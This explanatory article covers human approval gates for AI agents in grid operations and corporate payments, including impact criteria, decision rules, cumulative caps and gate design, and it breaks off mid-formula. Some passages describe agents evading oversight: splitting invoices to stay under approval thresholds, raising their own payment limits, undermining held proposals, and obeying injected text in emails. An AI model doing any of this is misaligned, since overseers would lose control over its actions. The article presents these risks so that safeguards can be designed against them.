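# Human approval of high-impact AI actions in energy and financial infrastructure

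## How grids and financial systems are run, and where AI acts in them

Human approval of high-impact AI actions is a safety arrangement in which a qualified person must accept certain actions chosen by software before they take effect. The software may operate a power grid, trade on a market or send money. It is increasingly an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using software tools or equipment. A high-impact action is one that could cause large, fast-spreading or hard-to-reverse harm if it is wrong, such as disconnecting a transmission line or transferring several million euros. An approval gate is a mechanism outside the AI system that holds such an action until an authorised person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects it.

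Machines already run most of the grid and the financial system without anyone's approval. A grid would collapse if a person had to confirm every correction to it, and an exchange matches orders faster than anyone could read them. So whether it makes sense to require human approval at a given point depends on how the grid or market works there and what the AI is doing.

### How a grid stays in balance

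Power stations must produce, at every moment, as much electricity as customers use (the load) plus what the wires lose. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares each large interconnected grid to a single machine that all the generators turn together. The speed of that machine is the frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. The machine speeds up when generation exceeds load and slows down when generation falls short.

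Several layers of control keep the speed steady, and the fastest work without outside instructions. Most generators have a governor, a device that raises output when frequency drops and lowers it when frequency rises. Electric motors also help a little, because they draw less power when they turn more slowly.

Above the governors sits automatic generation control, a program that adjusts power stations from a central point. Each part of the grid has a balancing authority, the organisation that matches generation to load in its area, and the program works from a number called the area control error. In simplified form:

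$$\text{ACE} = (T_{\text{actual}} - T_{\text{scheduled}}) + \beta\,(f_{\text{actual}} - f_{\text{scheduled}})$$

Here $T$ is the net power flowing out of the area, $f$ is the frequency, and $\beta$, which is roughly proportional to the size of the area, converts a frequency error into megawatts. Suppose an area sends out 30 megawatts less than it has sold, its $\beta$ is 500 megawatts per hertz, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz. Then the error is −30 + 500 × (−0.02) = −40 megawatts. The area is 40 megawatts short, so the program raises output. Texas and Quebec each have only one balancing authority, so they need only the frequency term.

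Dispatch is the slower decision about which power stations should run and at what level. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*, balancing authorities use a load forecast to commit generating units for each hour of the next day, then adjust their output in real time as actual load departs from the forecast. They call on the cheapest units first, as far as transmission lines allow, and hold others in reserve in case a large unit fails.

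Protection relays, by contrast, protect individual pieces of equipment. A relay measures current and voltage on a line, transformer or generator and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, whether or not the grid can spare that equipment. Generators likewise disconnect themselves when frequency falls too far, which removes supply and lowers the frequency further. Such automatic responses can make an emergency worse even when they work as designed and involve no AI. The Texas grid came close to collapsing this way in February 2021. Extreme cold knocked out a great deal of generation, the drop in frequency triggered more losses, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had to order utilities to cut customers off in rotation over three days.

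Human operators oversee all this. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes how its operators manage the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. They direct power companies to raise or lower generation, watch transmission lines for overloads, and continually analyse what could go wrong next. They train for eight weeks a year. An organisation like PJM does not own the power stations or the lines, so its instructions go to another company before any equipment moves.

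Operators see the grid through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The main tool is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which shows measurements from remote sites and lets an operator control equipment there. Other programs estimate the state of the grid where meters are missing or have failed, and test what would happen if a given line or generator went out of service. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) found that these tools share little with one another, so operators have to read each output separately and connect the information themselves. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms.

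The same study for the Department of Energy found that some of an operator's tasks are routine and dull, yet a slip in them could seriously harm reliability. Others are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career but must still be able to. Anyone who assigns operators to review an AI agent's proposals should expect that the common proposals will be boring and that the dangerous ones may be unlike anything the operators have handled.

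### The path of an order and of a payment

An investor who wants to buy or sell securities, such as shares, sends an order to a broker. Before the order reaches the exchange, the broker's systems check that the price is near the market price, that the quantity is within the client's limit, and that the client has the money or the shares. The exchange's matching engine, a program that holds the outstanding buy and sell orders, then pairs the order with one on the other side, usually taking the best price first and, at equal prices, the earliest arrival.

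A match binds both parties before any shares or money change hands. A clearing house commonly steps in between buyer and seller, so that each has a claim on the clearing house rather than on the other, and it offsets each firm's purchases against its sales to reduce what the firm owes. At settlement, the last step, a securities depository moves the shares to the buyer against payment, normally one business day after the trade in the United States. Nobody has a right to reconsider during that day, so a check on whether the order was sensible has to come before the match.

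A company's payment starts as an instruction that names the payee, the account, the amount and the date. Someone with authority releases it to the bank. The bank checks that the funds are there and screens the payment for fraud and sanctioned payees, then sends it into a payment system, where the two banks settle with each other. Many large payments go through real-time gross settlement, in which each payment settles individually across accounts at the central bank. Once it has settled, the payment is final, and the sender can only ask for the money back. Other systems collect payments into batches and settle the net amounts later, which may leave some time for a recall.

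Release is therefore the last step the company controls, and treasury departments have long put a human signature there. A grid control room has no single equivalent step. The operator's instruction is one input alongside many automatic ones, and the equipment keeps responding before, during and after the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by its relation to the system's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time. Relays and matching engines run with the human out of the loop, while automatic generation control runs with an operator on the loop.

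An older scale makes finer distinctions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater equipment. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) restated them in the form most later writers use. The scale does not group its levels by the loop terms, so the match in the last column is approximate.

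| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if intervention is still possible |
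| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Mostly out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for approval gates. If the reviewer doesn't respond because they are on the phone, asleep or overwhelmed by alarms, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This difference is easy to miss on a screen because both levels can show the same proposal with the same two buttons.

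Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also recognised that a single level of automation is not enough to describe a whole system. They split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A system might collect and interpret data almost entirely by itself and still leave the final act to a person. Calling that system "human in the loop" would describe the last function accurately but leave out the other three.

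### Where AI acts on the grid

Governors, relays and generation control execute actions, but they run on physics, fixed thresholds and formulas like the one above. Modern AI has mostly been used for forecasts and advice. In November 2024, when NERC published its white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, operators were describing assistants and experiments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published the same month, was hopeful about the technology but warned that its potential would take time to realize. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a briefing from an international group of system operators, covered custom assistants for staff questions about policies and procedures, and research into automated decision support that was still being scoped.

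Nine months later, little had changed in Texas. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the state of charge of storage and the demand of large flexible loads, and detecting anomalies in market prices. It describes real-time recommendations to operators as a possible use. ERCOT was wary of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because they have had little training data from the power industry, lack safety guardrails, are not adapted to physical principles, and produce probabilistic output that limits how far anyone can rely on them in critical applications. It saw a role for them as supporting tools under expert oversight.

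In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan announced a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) that would use language models to help manage requests for planned maintenance. The system was in operation by 2026, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), an account of an industry panel. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generation out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Each night, a group of AI agents now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies, but human reviewers still make the final decisions. Other agents answer questions about procedures or monitor critical outages as conditions change.

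This is the clearest case of agents in daily use at a grid operator, but Khuhro's account deserves some caution because he is a senior vice president at OATI, which built and sells the system. His figures measure speed, and he gave none for how often the agents miss a dangerous combination of outages. Some of the agents start work without a prompt from a person, but they produce only analysis, alerts and advice, and they don't control breakers.

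Research prototypes come closer to the equipment. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, presented two tools from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American government laboratory. eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. SEA-IT reads alarms and suggests responses, and Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, described it as running on local computers. In Kroposki's illustration, SEA-IT shows the operator three yes-or-no questions, on whether to restart a data link, rerun a power-flow study, and redispatch generation. The first action restores measurements and the second only uses computing time, but the third changes the output of power stations. Because all three questions appear in the same format, an operator who has just typed "Y" twice may not notice that the third is different in kind.

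Other developers also keep the person in the decision, at least for now. Argonne National Laboratory calls its GridMind agents a reasoning co-pilot for operators. Amazon Web Services (2026) has proposed an agentic "co-operator" that lays out risks, consequences and options, with a human in charge of the assessment and the decision. But Kroposki's list of functions for a future control room includes more automation "especially in emergency condition", when a reviewer has the least time. Developers may be keeping people in the decision as much because of the stage the technology has reached as because of any settled view of who should decide.

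### Where AI acts in finance

Finance is further along in adopting AI. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, concludes that adoption has accelerated since 2024 and is most advanced at internationally active banks, large trading firms and asset managers, and payment providers.

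That judgement draws on older data, including a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of responding firms already used AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. Those percentages don't distinguish firms that use AI to summarise documents from firms that let it decide on loans. The survey's figures on autonomy are more useful. Of the AI uses that firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures cover only the UK and date from before most firms had tried agents, and today's shares are probably higher.

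Much of the AI used in finance is also advisory. Assistants help traders compare hedging strategies, and language models draft reports on suspected money laundering. At one mid-sized bank, a tool that extracts financial data and drafts loan proposals cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted the data with over 80% accuracy, so a credit officer still has to check the numbers.

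Unlike grid operators, financial firms have long let statistical models decide individual cases. Banks use them to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans, and machine learning is well established in algorithmic and high-frequency trading. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that anyone uses generative AI for fully autonomous trading, but firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare execution instructions. These agents do not place the trades, and letting them do so would take a change of permissions more than new technology.

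In one case from the same report, a large international bank built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, and no team could review decisions at that rate. So its fraud analysts approve each new rule before it goes live, and the rule then applies to payments automatically. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though this comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to the agent. The analysts are in the loop for each rule but at most on the loop for the payments it affects, so a bad rule they approve could block thousands of legitimate payments before anyone looks at one.

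### Two invented examples

In both sectors, the newest agents mostly prepare an action and leave a person to release it. Two examples illustrate this arrangement. Their organisations, agents and figures are invented.

The grid agent works in the control room of a regional transmission operator. It reads SCADA measurements, weather forecasts and the maintenance schedule, and runs power-flow studies. It then proposes switching, which means opening or closing circuit breakers to reroute power, or a set-point for a 100-megawatt battery, which is the rate at which it should charge or discharge. For example, when a transmission line nears its limit on a hot afternoon, the agent might propose opening a breaker at a neighbouring substation and discharging the battery at 60 megawatts. The operator on shift accepts or rejects the proposal. If the agent's record of which breakers are closed is out of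 date, the switching could overload a second line.

A manufacturer with about 400 suppliers uses the treasury agent to read invoices and emails, match them to purchase orders, and prepare payments in the bank's online portal. One Friday the agent prepares a €2.4 million payment to a long-standing supplier whose account number was changed that week because of an email. A treasury officer accepts or rejects the payment. If the officer accepts it, the bank sends the money by real-time gross settlement. If the email came from a fraudster, the manufacturer will very likely not get the money back.

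On the 1978 scale, both agents are at level 5 because they act only after a person approves. They look much more automated across the four functions of the later model, because each agent gathers the information, interprets it and picks a single course of action before the person is involved. The operator and the treasury officer each see a proposal with the agent's justification, which already includes the stale breaker record in the operator's case and the forged email in the treasury officer's.

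## What makes an action high-impact

The treasury agent may prepare hundreds of payments a week, and the grid agent may adjust its battery every few minutes. Nobody could review all of these actions carefully, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones need human approval. The usual answer is "the high-impact ones", but how well that works depends on how "high-impact" is defined.

### Five properties

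Whether an action counts as high-impact depends on how large the loss could be, how reversible the action is, how fast harm would spread, how many parties it would affect, and how uncertain the outcome is.

The first property to consider is the size of the possible loss, because the others hardly matter when the loss is trivial. A €12 payment to the wrong stationery shop does little harm even if it is irreversible. Size should be judged by the worst credible result, including losses to people outside the company that runs the agent. For a payment this is usually the amount, while for a switching action it might be the cost of a blackout to everyone downstream of the breaker.

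Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of it must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A settled payment to a fraudster meets only the first condition. In one of their database tests, deleting a table that an agent had added made the database look as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone else had since entered. Similarly, an operator can reclose a circuit breaker in seconds, but customers will still have lost power while it was open.

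Speed of spread is how far an error gets before anyone can stop it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which later steps use to order far too much or too little. On a grid, an overloaded line can disconnect and push its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

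The number of parties affected matters separately from the total loss, because a company can negotiate with one supplier but not easily with 40,000 households that never agreed to the risk. Uncertainty about the outcome, meaning the width of the range of possible results, also matters. Two switching plans might save the same amount on average, but one with a small chance of causing a blackout deserves a closer look. Stale measurements and actions nobody has tried both widen the range.

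### Impact, system risk and confidence

All five properties describe an action or its circumstances. Regulators often classify whole AI systems instead, as the EU AI Act does with its high-risk categories. That can be a sensible way to decide how much testing a system needs, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of the system's thousand daily actions should wait for human approval.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos uses a single agent to handle all of its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets and other easily reversed requests (60% of tickets) without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for moderate requests, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data (30%), and it may not handle security changes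 or permissions (10%).

A system's degree of autonomy can also be a misleading guide to its impact. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, judge the actions of a fully autonomous agent that only reads data to be less risky than those of an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can change this comparison. Even the name of the tool may be too coarse a guide. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to a command together with its details, because the same delete command can remove a filtered selection or everything.

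Impact also differs from the model's confidence. Confidence bears on how likely an action is to be wrong, and impact on how bad it would be if it were. It is tempting to let the agent act when it is sure and ask when it isn't, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out when that would be optimal. An agent should hand a decision to a person if its probability of being right is below

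$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

where $c_\ell$ is the cost of the person's work and $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action. If review costs $100 and an error costs $5 million, the agent would have to be 99.998% sure before acting alone.

Language models' estimates of their own accuracy are not nearly that good. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, but the models were right only 75% to 80% of the time. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. The eight did not include the strongest models of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a better model would not fully solve the problem, since the treasury agent could be very confident in a changed account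 number because the forged email was convincing.

### A decision rule

Likelihood still matters, because it would be wasteful to review an action that almost never goes wrong and costs little when it does. A simple rule is to require approval when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > r + c\,t + (1-p)\,f\,V$$

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, where $p$ is the chance that the proposal is harmful, $d$ the chance that review prevents the harm, and $L$ the loss if the harm occurs. The right side is the cost of review: the reviewer's work ($r$), the cost of delay per minute ($c$) times the minutes of delay ($t$), and the value lost by rejecting a good proposal, which depends on the rate of wrongful rejection ($f$) and the value lost each time ($V$).

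The table shows the rule applied to a $5 million payment to a new payee and to a 2-megawatt change in the output of the grid agent's battery. All the numbers are invented, including $d$ and $f$, which a real organisation would have to measure.

| Quantity | $5 million payment | 2-megawatt battery change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, $p$ | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance that review prevents it, $d$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
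| Loss, $L$ | $5,000,000 | $200 |
| Reviewer's work, $r$ | $40 | $3 |
| Delay, $c \cdot t$ | $0.50 × 120 minutes = $60 | $1 × 2 minutes = $2 |
| Wrongful rejection, $(1-p) \cdot f \cdot V$ | about 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 | about 0.05 × $20 = $1 |
| Loss prevented by review | $3,000 | $1 |
| Cost of review | $120 | $6 |

Only the payment needs approval, even though the battery change is ten times as likely to be wrong. Delaying the payment is cheap, at about 50 cents a minute in interest on $5 million at 5% a year.

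It is often more useful to use the rule to find the break-even point. With the other numbers fixed, reviewing the payment is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 25,000 such payments is harmful. A treasurer who does not know whether the true rate is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 can still be confident that it is above 1 in 25,000. For the battery, review is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $1,200. It might well do so if a nearby line is close to its limit, so a threshold for the battery should depend on the state of the grid as well as the number of megawatts.

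*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for an AI agent that can pass its task to a more capable one. At the last step, the junior agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below $q - \gamma/L$, where $q$ is the senior's chance of being right and $\gamma$ is the cost of asking. Under that rule, escalation is worthwhile only if the senior is more reliable, however large the loss $L$. An approval gate can help even when the reviewer is less accurate at the task than the agent, because the reviewer doesn't redo the work. A treasury officer who would match invoices less accurately than the agent can still notice that a supplier's bank account has moved to another country.

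The rule also assumes that a loss of $5 million is exactly five times as bad as a loss of $1 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million should set $L$ higher than the amount of the payment.

### Actions that a simple threshold misses

A bigger weakness is that the rule applies to each action separately. Suppose the grid agent may change the battery's set-point by 2 megawatts without approval. Thirty such changes in the same direction add up to 60 megawatts, the same discharge that the operator had to approve when the agent proposed it in one step. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits, including rate limits and budget caps, partly because actions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. For the battery, a cumulative cap should limit how far the set-point can move from the last one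 a person approved. If the count reset every hour, the set-point could still drift far over a day.

Small actions also deserve some review because errors build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a share $a$ of actions that go ahead unreviewed, a review cost $c_r$, and a harm $h$ per unreviewed action that grows as more of the actions around it go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is then

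$$C(a) = (1-a)\,c_r + a\,h\,(1+\beta a)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that growth. If $\beta$ is zero and harm costs less than review, the best policy is to review nothing, which is also what the rule above would suggest. With $\beta$ above zero, the cheapest share is $a^* = (c_r-h)/(2\beta h)$, provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the worked example, harm is a third of the cost of review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an operator might want to look at some battery changes that would never justify approval one by one.

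Payments raise the same problem, and fraud makes it harder to handle. If the treasury agent needs approval above €100,000, then 25 payments of €96,000 move €2.4 million without a single approval. A fraudster might send separate invoices to avoid approval. An agent told to pay suppliers quickly might also split invoices, because small payments go through sooner. A cap on the total per payee over 30 days would catch both. The manufacturer also needs a cap on the total to all recently added payees, since a fraudster can open several accounts.

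The count has to include every transfer out of the company's bank account, whichever agent sent it. Hsu and colleagues point out that agents can together carry out an action that none could carry out alone. For example, one agent might retrieve data, another build a transaction and a third submit it.

Rules that take account of an agent's earlier steps need not produce many more approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested one such rule on recorded runs of an agent. Once the agent had read any data, the rule required approval for every later step that could send something outside, unless the destination was on an approved list. In the 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful step, the rule would have held that step every time, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have held it in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have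 produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because all 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and all the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Changing the limits themselves would defeat every cap described so far. If the agent raises its own payment threshold from €100,000 to €5 million, the immediate loss is zero, so such a change is best rated by the worst action it newly permits. Hsu and colleagues describe changes to permissions and infrastructure as "irreversible and risk-amplifying", and they also grade creating new agents or granting them credentials as amplifying. The same reasoning applies to less obvious settings, such as the list of approved payees or the rated capacity of a line in the grid agent's model. Dayos does not let its agent change permissions at all,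 which seems the safest choice for any setting that determines what the agent may do without review.

An approval gate can only hold actions that the agent proposes, so it can't catch a failure to act. If grid frequency is falling and the agent never proposes load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid, the reviewer has nothing to reject. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, count such omissions, along with wrong actions, among the central weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure. Caps don't help here either, so the grid operator has to define the condition that calls for a response. An alarm or automatic relay can then take over if frequency stays too low and no proposal has arrived.

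The decision rule also fails here because delay no longer does a steady amount of harm per minute. It may do little damage until the time to harm (the interval between when a response is due and when serious damage becomes unavoidable) has passed, and then bring down the whole grid. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore leave the prevention of cascading failures to automation, because people are physically too slow, and reserve human approval for restoring and reconfiguring service.

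A single company can do least about actions that are harmless alone but harmful when many firms take them together. If 500 batteries each begin to draw 2 megawatts because their agents read the same price signal, the grid suddenly has to supply another 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A reviewer at any one of those firms would be right to approve the change based on the information available. The same could happen if many trading agents sold the same bond after the same headline. Only someone who sees the total, usually the grid operator or the exchange, can cap it. A vendor that supplies the same agent to many firms might also be able to limit what those agents do at once.

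### When nobody can estimate the odds

A more basic objection is that $p$ and $L$ are unknowable for the disasters that matter most. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that cascading failures in infrastructure go beyond the assumptions behind people's models, and that some crises remain unintelligible even in hindsight. Even after 10,000 switching actions without a disaster, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the standard 95% bound for an event that has not yet occurred. With a loss of $1 billion and $d$ at 0.6, the value of reviewing one switching action is then anywhere between nothing and $180,000, which is too wide a range for setting a threshold.

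An alternative to estimating each action's impact is to list in advance which actions need approval. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes sending every irreversible action to a person, even if it appears to comply with all the rules. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions of financial agents into 12 classes, ranging from reading data to moving funds to changing permissions and creating other agents. Huang and Zhou suggest first blocking forbidden actions, then allowing those known to be low-risk, and sending everything else to a person. Waghmare and Sufi likewise put any unrecognised command in their most severe class, so both approaches give unforeseen actions more scrutiny rather than less.

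Lists still depend on judgement, but people can make those judgements in advance and without time pressure. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. He had mostly approved suggestions from an AI system, so the comparison can't show which ratings were right. But the disagreements often resulted from different assumptions, such as who can carry out a recovery and whether it counts if an outsider sees the change. A useful list has to state those assumptions and exclude small cases, because a manufacturer that sent every irreversible payment to a person for approval would have to send all its payments.

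Lists and estimates therefore suit different actions. A company makes enough payments to learn roughly how often they go wrong, and it can use the decision rule to choose the amount above which a person must look. It can't do that for blackouts, so switching should be on the list whatever the arithmetic suggests. For the two invented agents, the result might look like this:

| Action | Agent may act alone | Reviewer must approve |
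|---|---|---|
| Battery set-point | Within 10 megawatts of the last approved value, with no nearby line above 90% of its limit | Any other change |
| Switching | Never | Always |
| Payment | Up to €100,000, to an established payee with unchanged account details, within the 30-day totals | Any other payment |
| Change to the list of payees | Never | Always |
| Change to caps, permissions or this list | Never | Not available to the agent, even with approval |

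### The 15-minute test

NERC did not use probabilities either when it decided which computers on the grid need protection from attackers. It calls a critical device a "BES Cyber Asset", where BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid. The definition covers a device that, if unavailable, degraded or misused, would harm grid facilities within 15 minutes of its "required operation, misoperation, or non-operation" (Federal Register, 2013). The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the definition in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013). Under those standards, companies sort the systems that contain such devices into low, medium and high impact, and the category determines the security requirements.

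The 15-minute concept is still in use as the technology changes. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved four new and 18 modified definitions in NERC's glossary, and the revisions take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A separate team drafting standards for cloud services has based a new term on the concept. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich criticises that team for leaving other terms undefined but considers the 15-minute concept valid.

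NERC's test improves on an approval gate by covering failures to act, because its definition includes "non-operation". Like a payment threshold, though, it can miss small harms that add up. FERC (2026) has had to strengthen requirements for low-impact systems because an attacker could use many of them in a coordinated attack.

The test also misses slow harm. Agents at the California grid operator analyse maintenance requests for the next day's outages. If they overlooked a dangerous combination of outages, it would cause no harm within 15 minutes, but it could leave the grid without a line it needs the following afternoon. An approval rule should cover that decision, and reviewers would have plenty of time to check it.

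Harm within 15 minutes can arise in two ways that call for opposite treatment. If a wrong action causes it, nobody is likely to catch the mistake in time, which is a good reason to have a person approve the action first. But if the harm comes from failing to act, waiting for a person is itself dangerous. An approval rule for switching therefore has to distinguish opening a breaker for planned maintenance from opening the same breaker to stop a cascading outage.

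## How an approval gate works and how it is specified

An approval gate enforces the list of actions that need approval by blocking the agent from carrying them out until a person has answered. Its parts are much the same on a power grid and in a treasury, but the settings have to differ, especially for what happens when nobody answers.

### From proposal to record

Suppose the grid agent plans to take a transmission line out of service on Tuesday afternoon so a crew can replace a cracked insulator. The agent can't operate the breakers itself, so it sends the gate a proposal that lists the operation, the line, the breaker at each end and the time, and attaches its reasons as separate text.

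The gate passes the proposal to a policy engine, a program that uses written rules to decide how to treat it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives such rules for agents that manage applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Under these rules, the engine refuses any command that sets the number of running copies of an application to zero. If the application is live, a command that sets any other number is held for approval.

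The engine's answer can include duties as well as a verdict. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, write this as

$$\text{Eval}(q, \Pi) = (d, \Gamma)$$

where $q$ is the request, $\Pi$ the set of policies, $d$ the decision and $\Gamma$ the duties that come with it, such as obtaining human approval or notifying someone. For the transmission line, $d$ might be "allow" and $\Gamma$ might be "get the shift operator's approval first, and log the result".

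The gate then saves the proposal and holds it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the saved copy includes the command, its parameters and a risk assessment, and the agent receives a notice with an estimated waiting time. The agent can do other work while it waits, so the grid agent would keep monitoring the rest of the grid until an operator is available. But it may also do something that undermines the held proposal, such as discharging a battery that the plan needs.

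The reviewer should see the action as the gate will execute it, which may differ from the agent's description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested approval screens that the gate generates from the command itself. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and these screens raised the share of harmful requests they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The test had no human participants, so it didn't measure how often people would catch the harmful requests.

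The reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal without changing it. If an operator wants to take the line out of service at 3 p.m. instead of 1 p.m., that is a new proposal, and the policy engine has to classify it again because the load may be higher at 3 p.m.

If the operator accepts, the gate checks the state of the grid once more and sends the command to the breakers. It must then check whether the command worked. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) records permission to send a command separately from evidence of its effect, because a command can be sent and still fail, as when a breaker jams or a bank refuses a payment. If a breaker jammed and the log ended at "approved", it would list a live line as out of service, endangering any crew about to touch it.

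### Outside the agent, with the only keys

Telling the agent to ask before it opens a line or pays a new supplier would be simpler than building a gate but less reliable, because a language model may misread or ignore an instruction, and an email or document that it reads may contain text that overrides one. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and requires every safeguard to work anyway. A gate that works under that assumption also covers the more ordinary case in which the agent is wrong.

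The gate has to run on a machine that the agent can't alter. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the rules, the users' keys and the passwords for other systems sit on a separate host, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. By default, that host refuses any tool that the rules don't cover. The reviewer's answer needs the same separation. If the treasury officer types "yes" into a chat window that the agent can also write to, the "yes" is weak evidence of approval because the agent could have written it.

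The gate must also hold the only credentials that can execute the action, meaning the passwords or cryptographic keys that the bank or the breaker controls will accept. If the manufacturer installs a gate but leaves the treasury agent with its old full bank login, the gate covers only the payments the agent happens to send through it. The agent should instead have a login that can prepare payments but can't release them. Likewise, the grid agent should have read-only access to SCADA, and its computer should have no network path to the substations.

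A stricter version issues a credential for a single task and withdraws it soon afterwards. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looking at such "just-in-time" credentials for agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST is still working out its baseline requirements, so an organisation building a gate now has no settled NIST standard to follow.

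If only the gate holds the credentials, the agent can't act when the gate crashes, and operators need a way to control the breakers without it. The engineers who maintain the gate's rules could also let a harmful action through by mistake, so their changes need a second person's approval too.

### One approval for one exact action

A treasury officer who approves a €2.4 million payment to one account has not approved the same payment to another, but software may record only that someone approved "the payment run" or "this session". Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight where they could test for this problem, the action that ran could differ from the one the reviewer had approved.

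European payment law addressed the same problem before AI agents existed. According to Kodathala and colleagues' summary of the rules for remote payments, the code a payer uses to approve a payment must be specific to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

A gate can extend this to every detail of an action by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In simplified form, the gate computes

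$$h = H(\text{action},\ \text{parameters},\ \text{conditions},\ \text{expiry},\ \text{one-time number})$$

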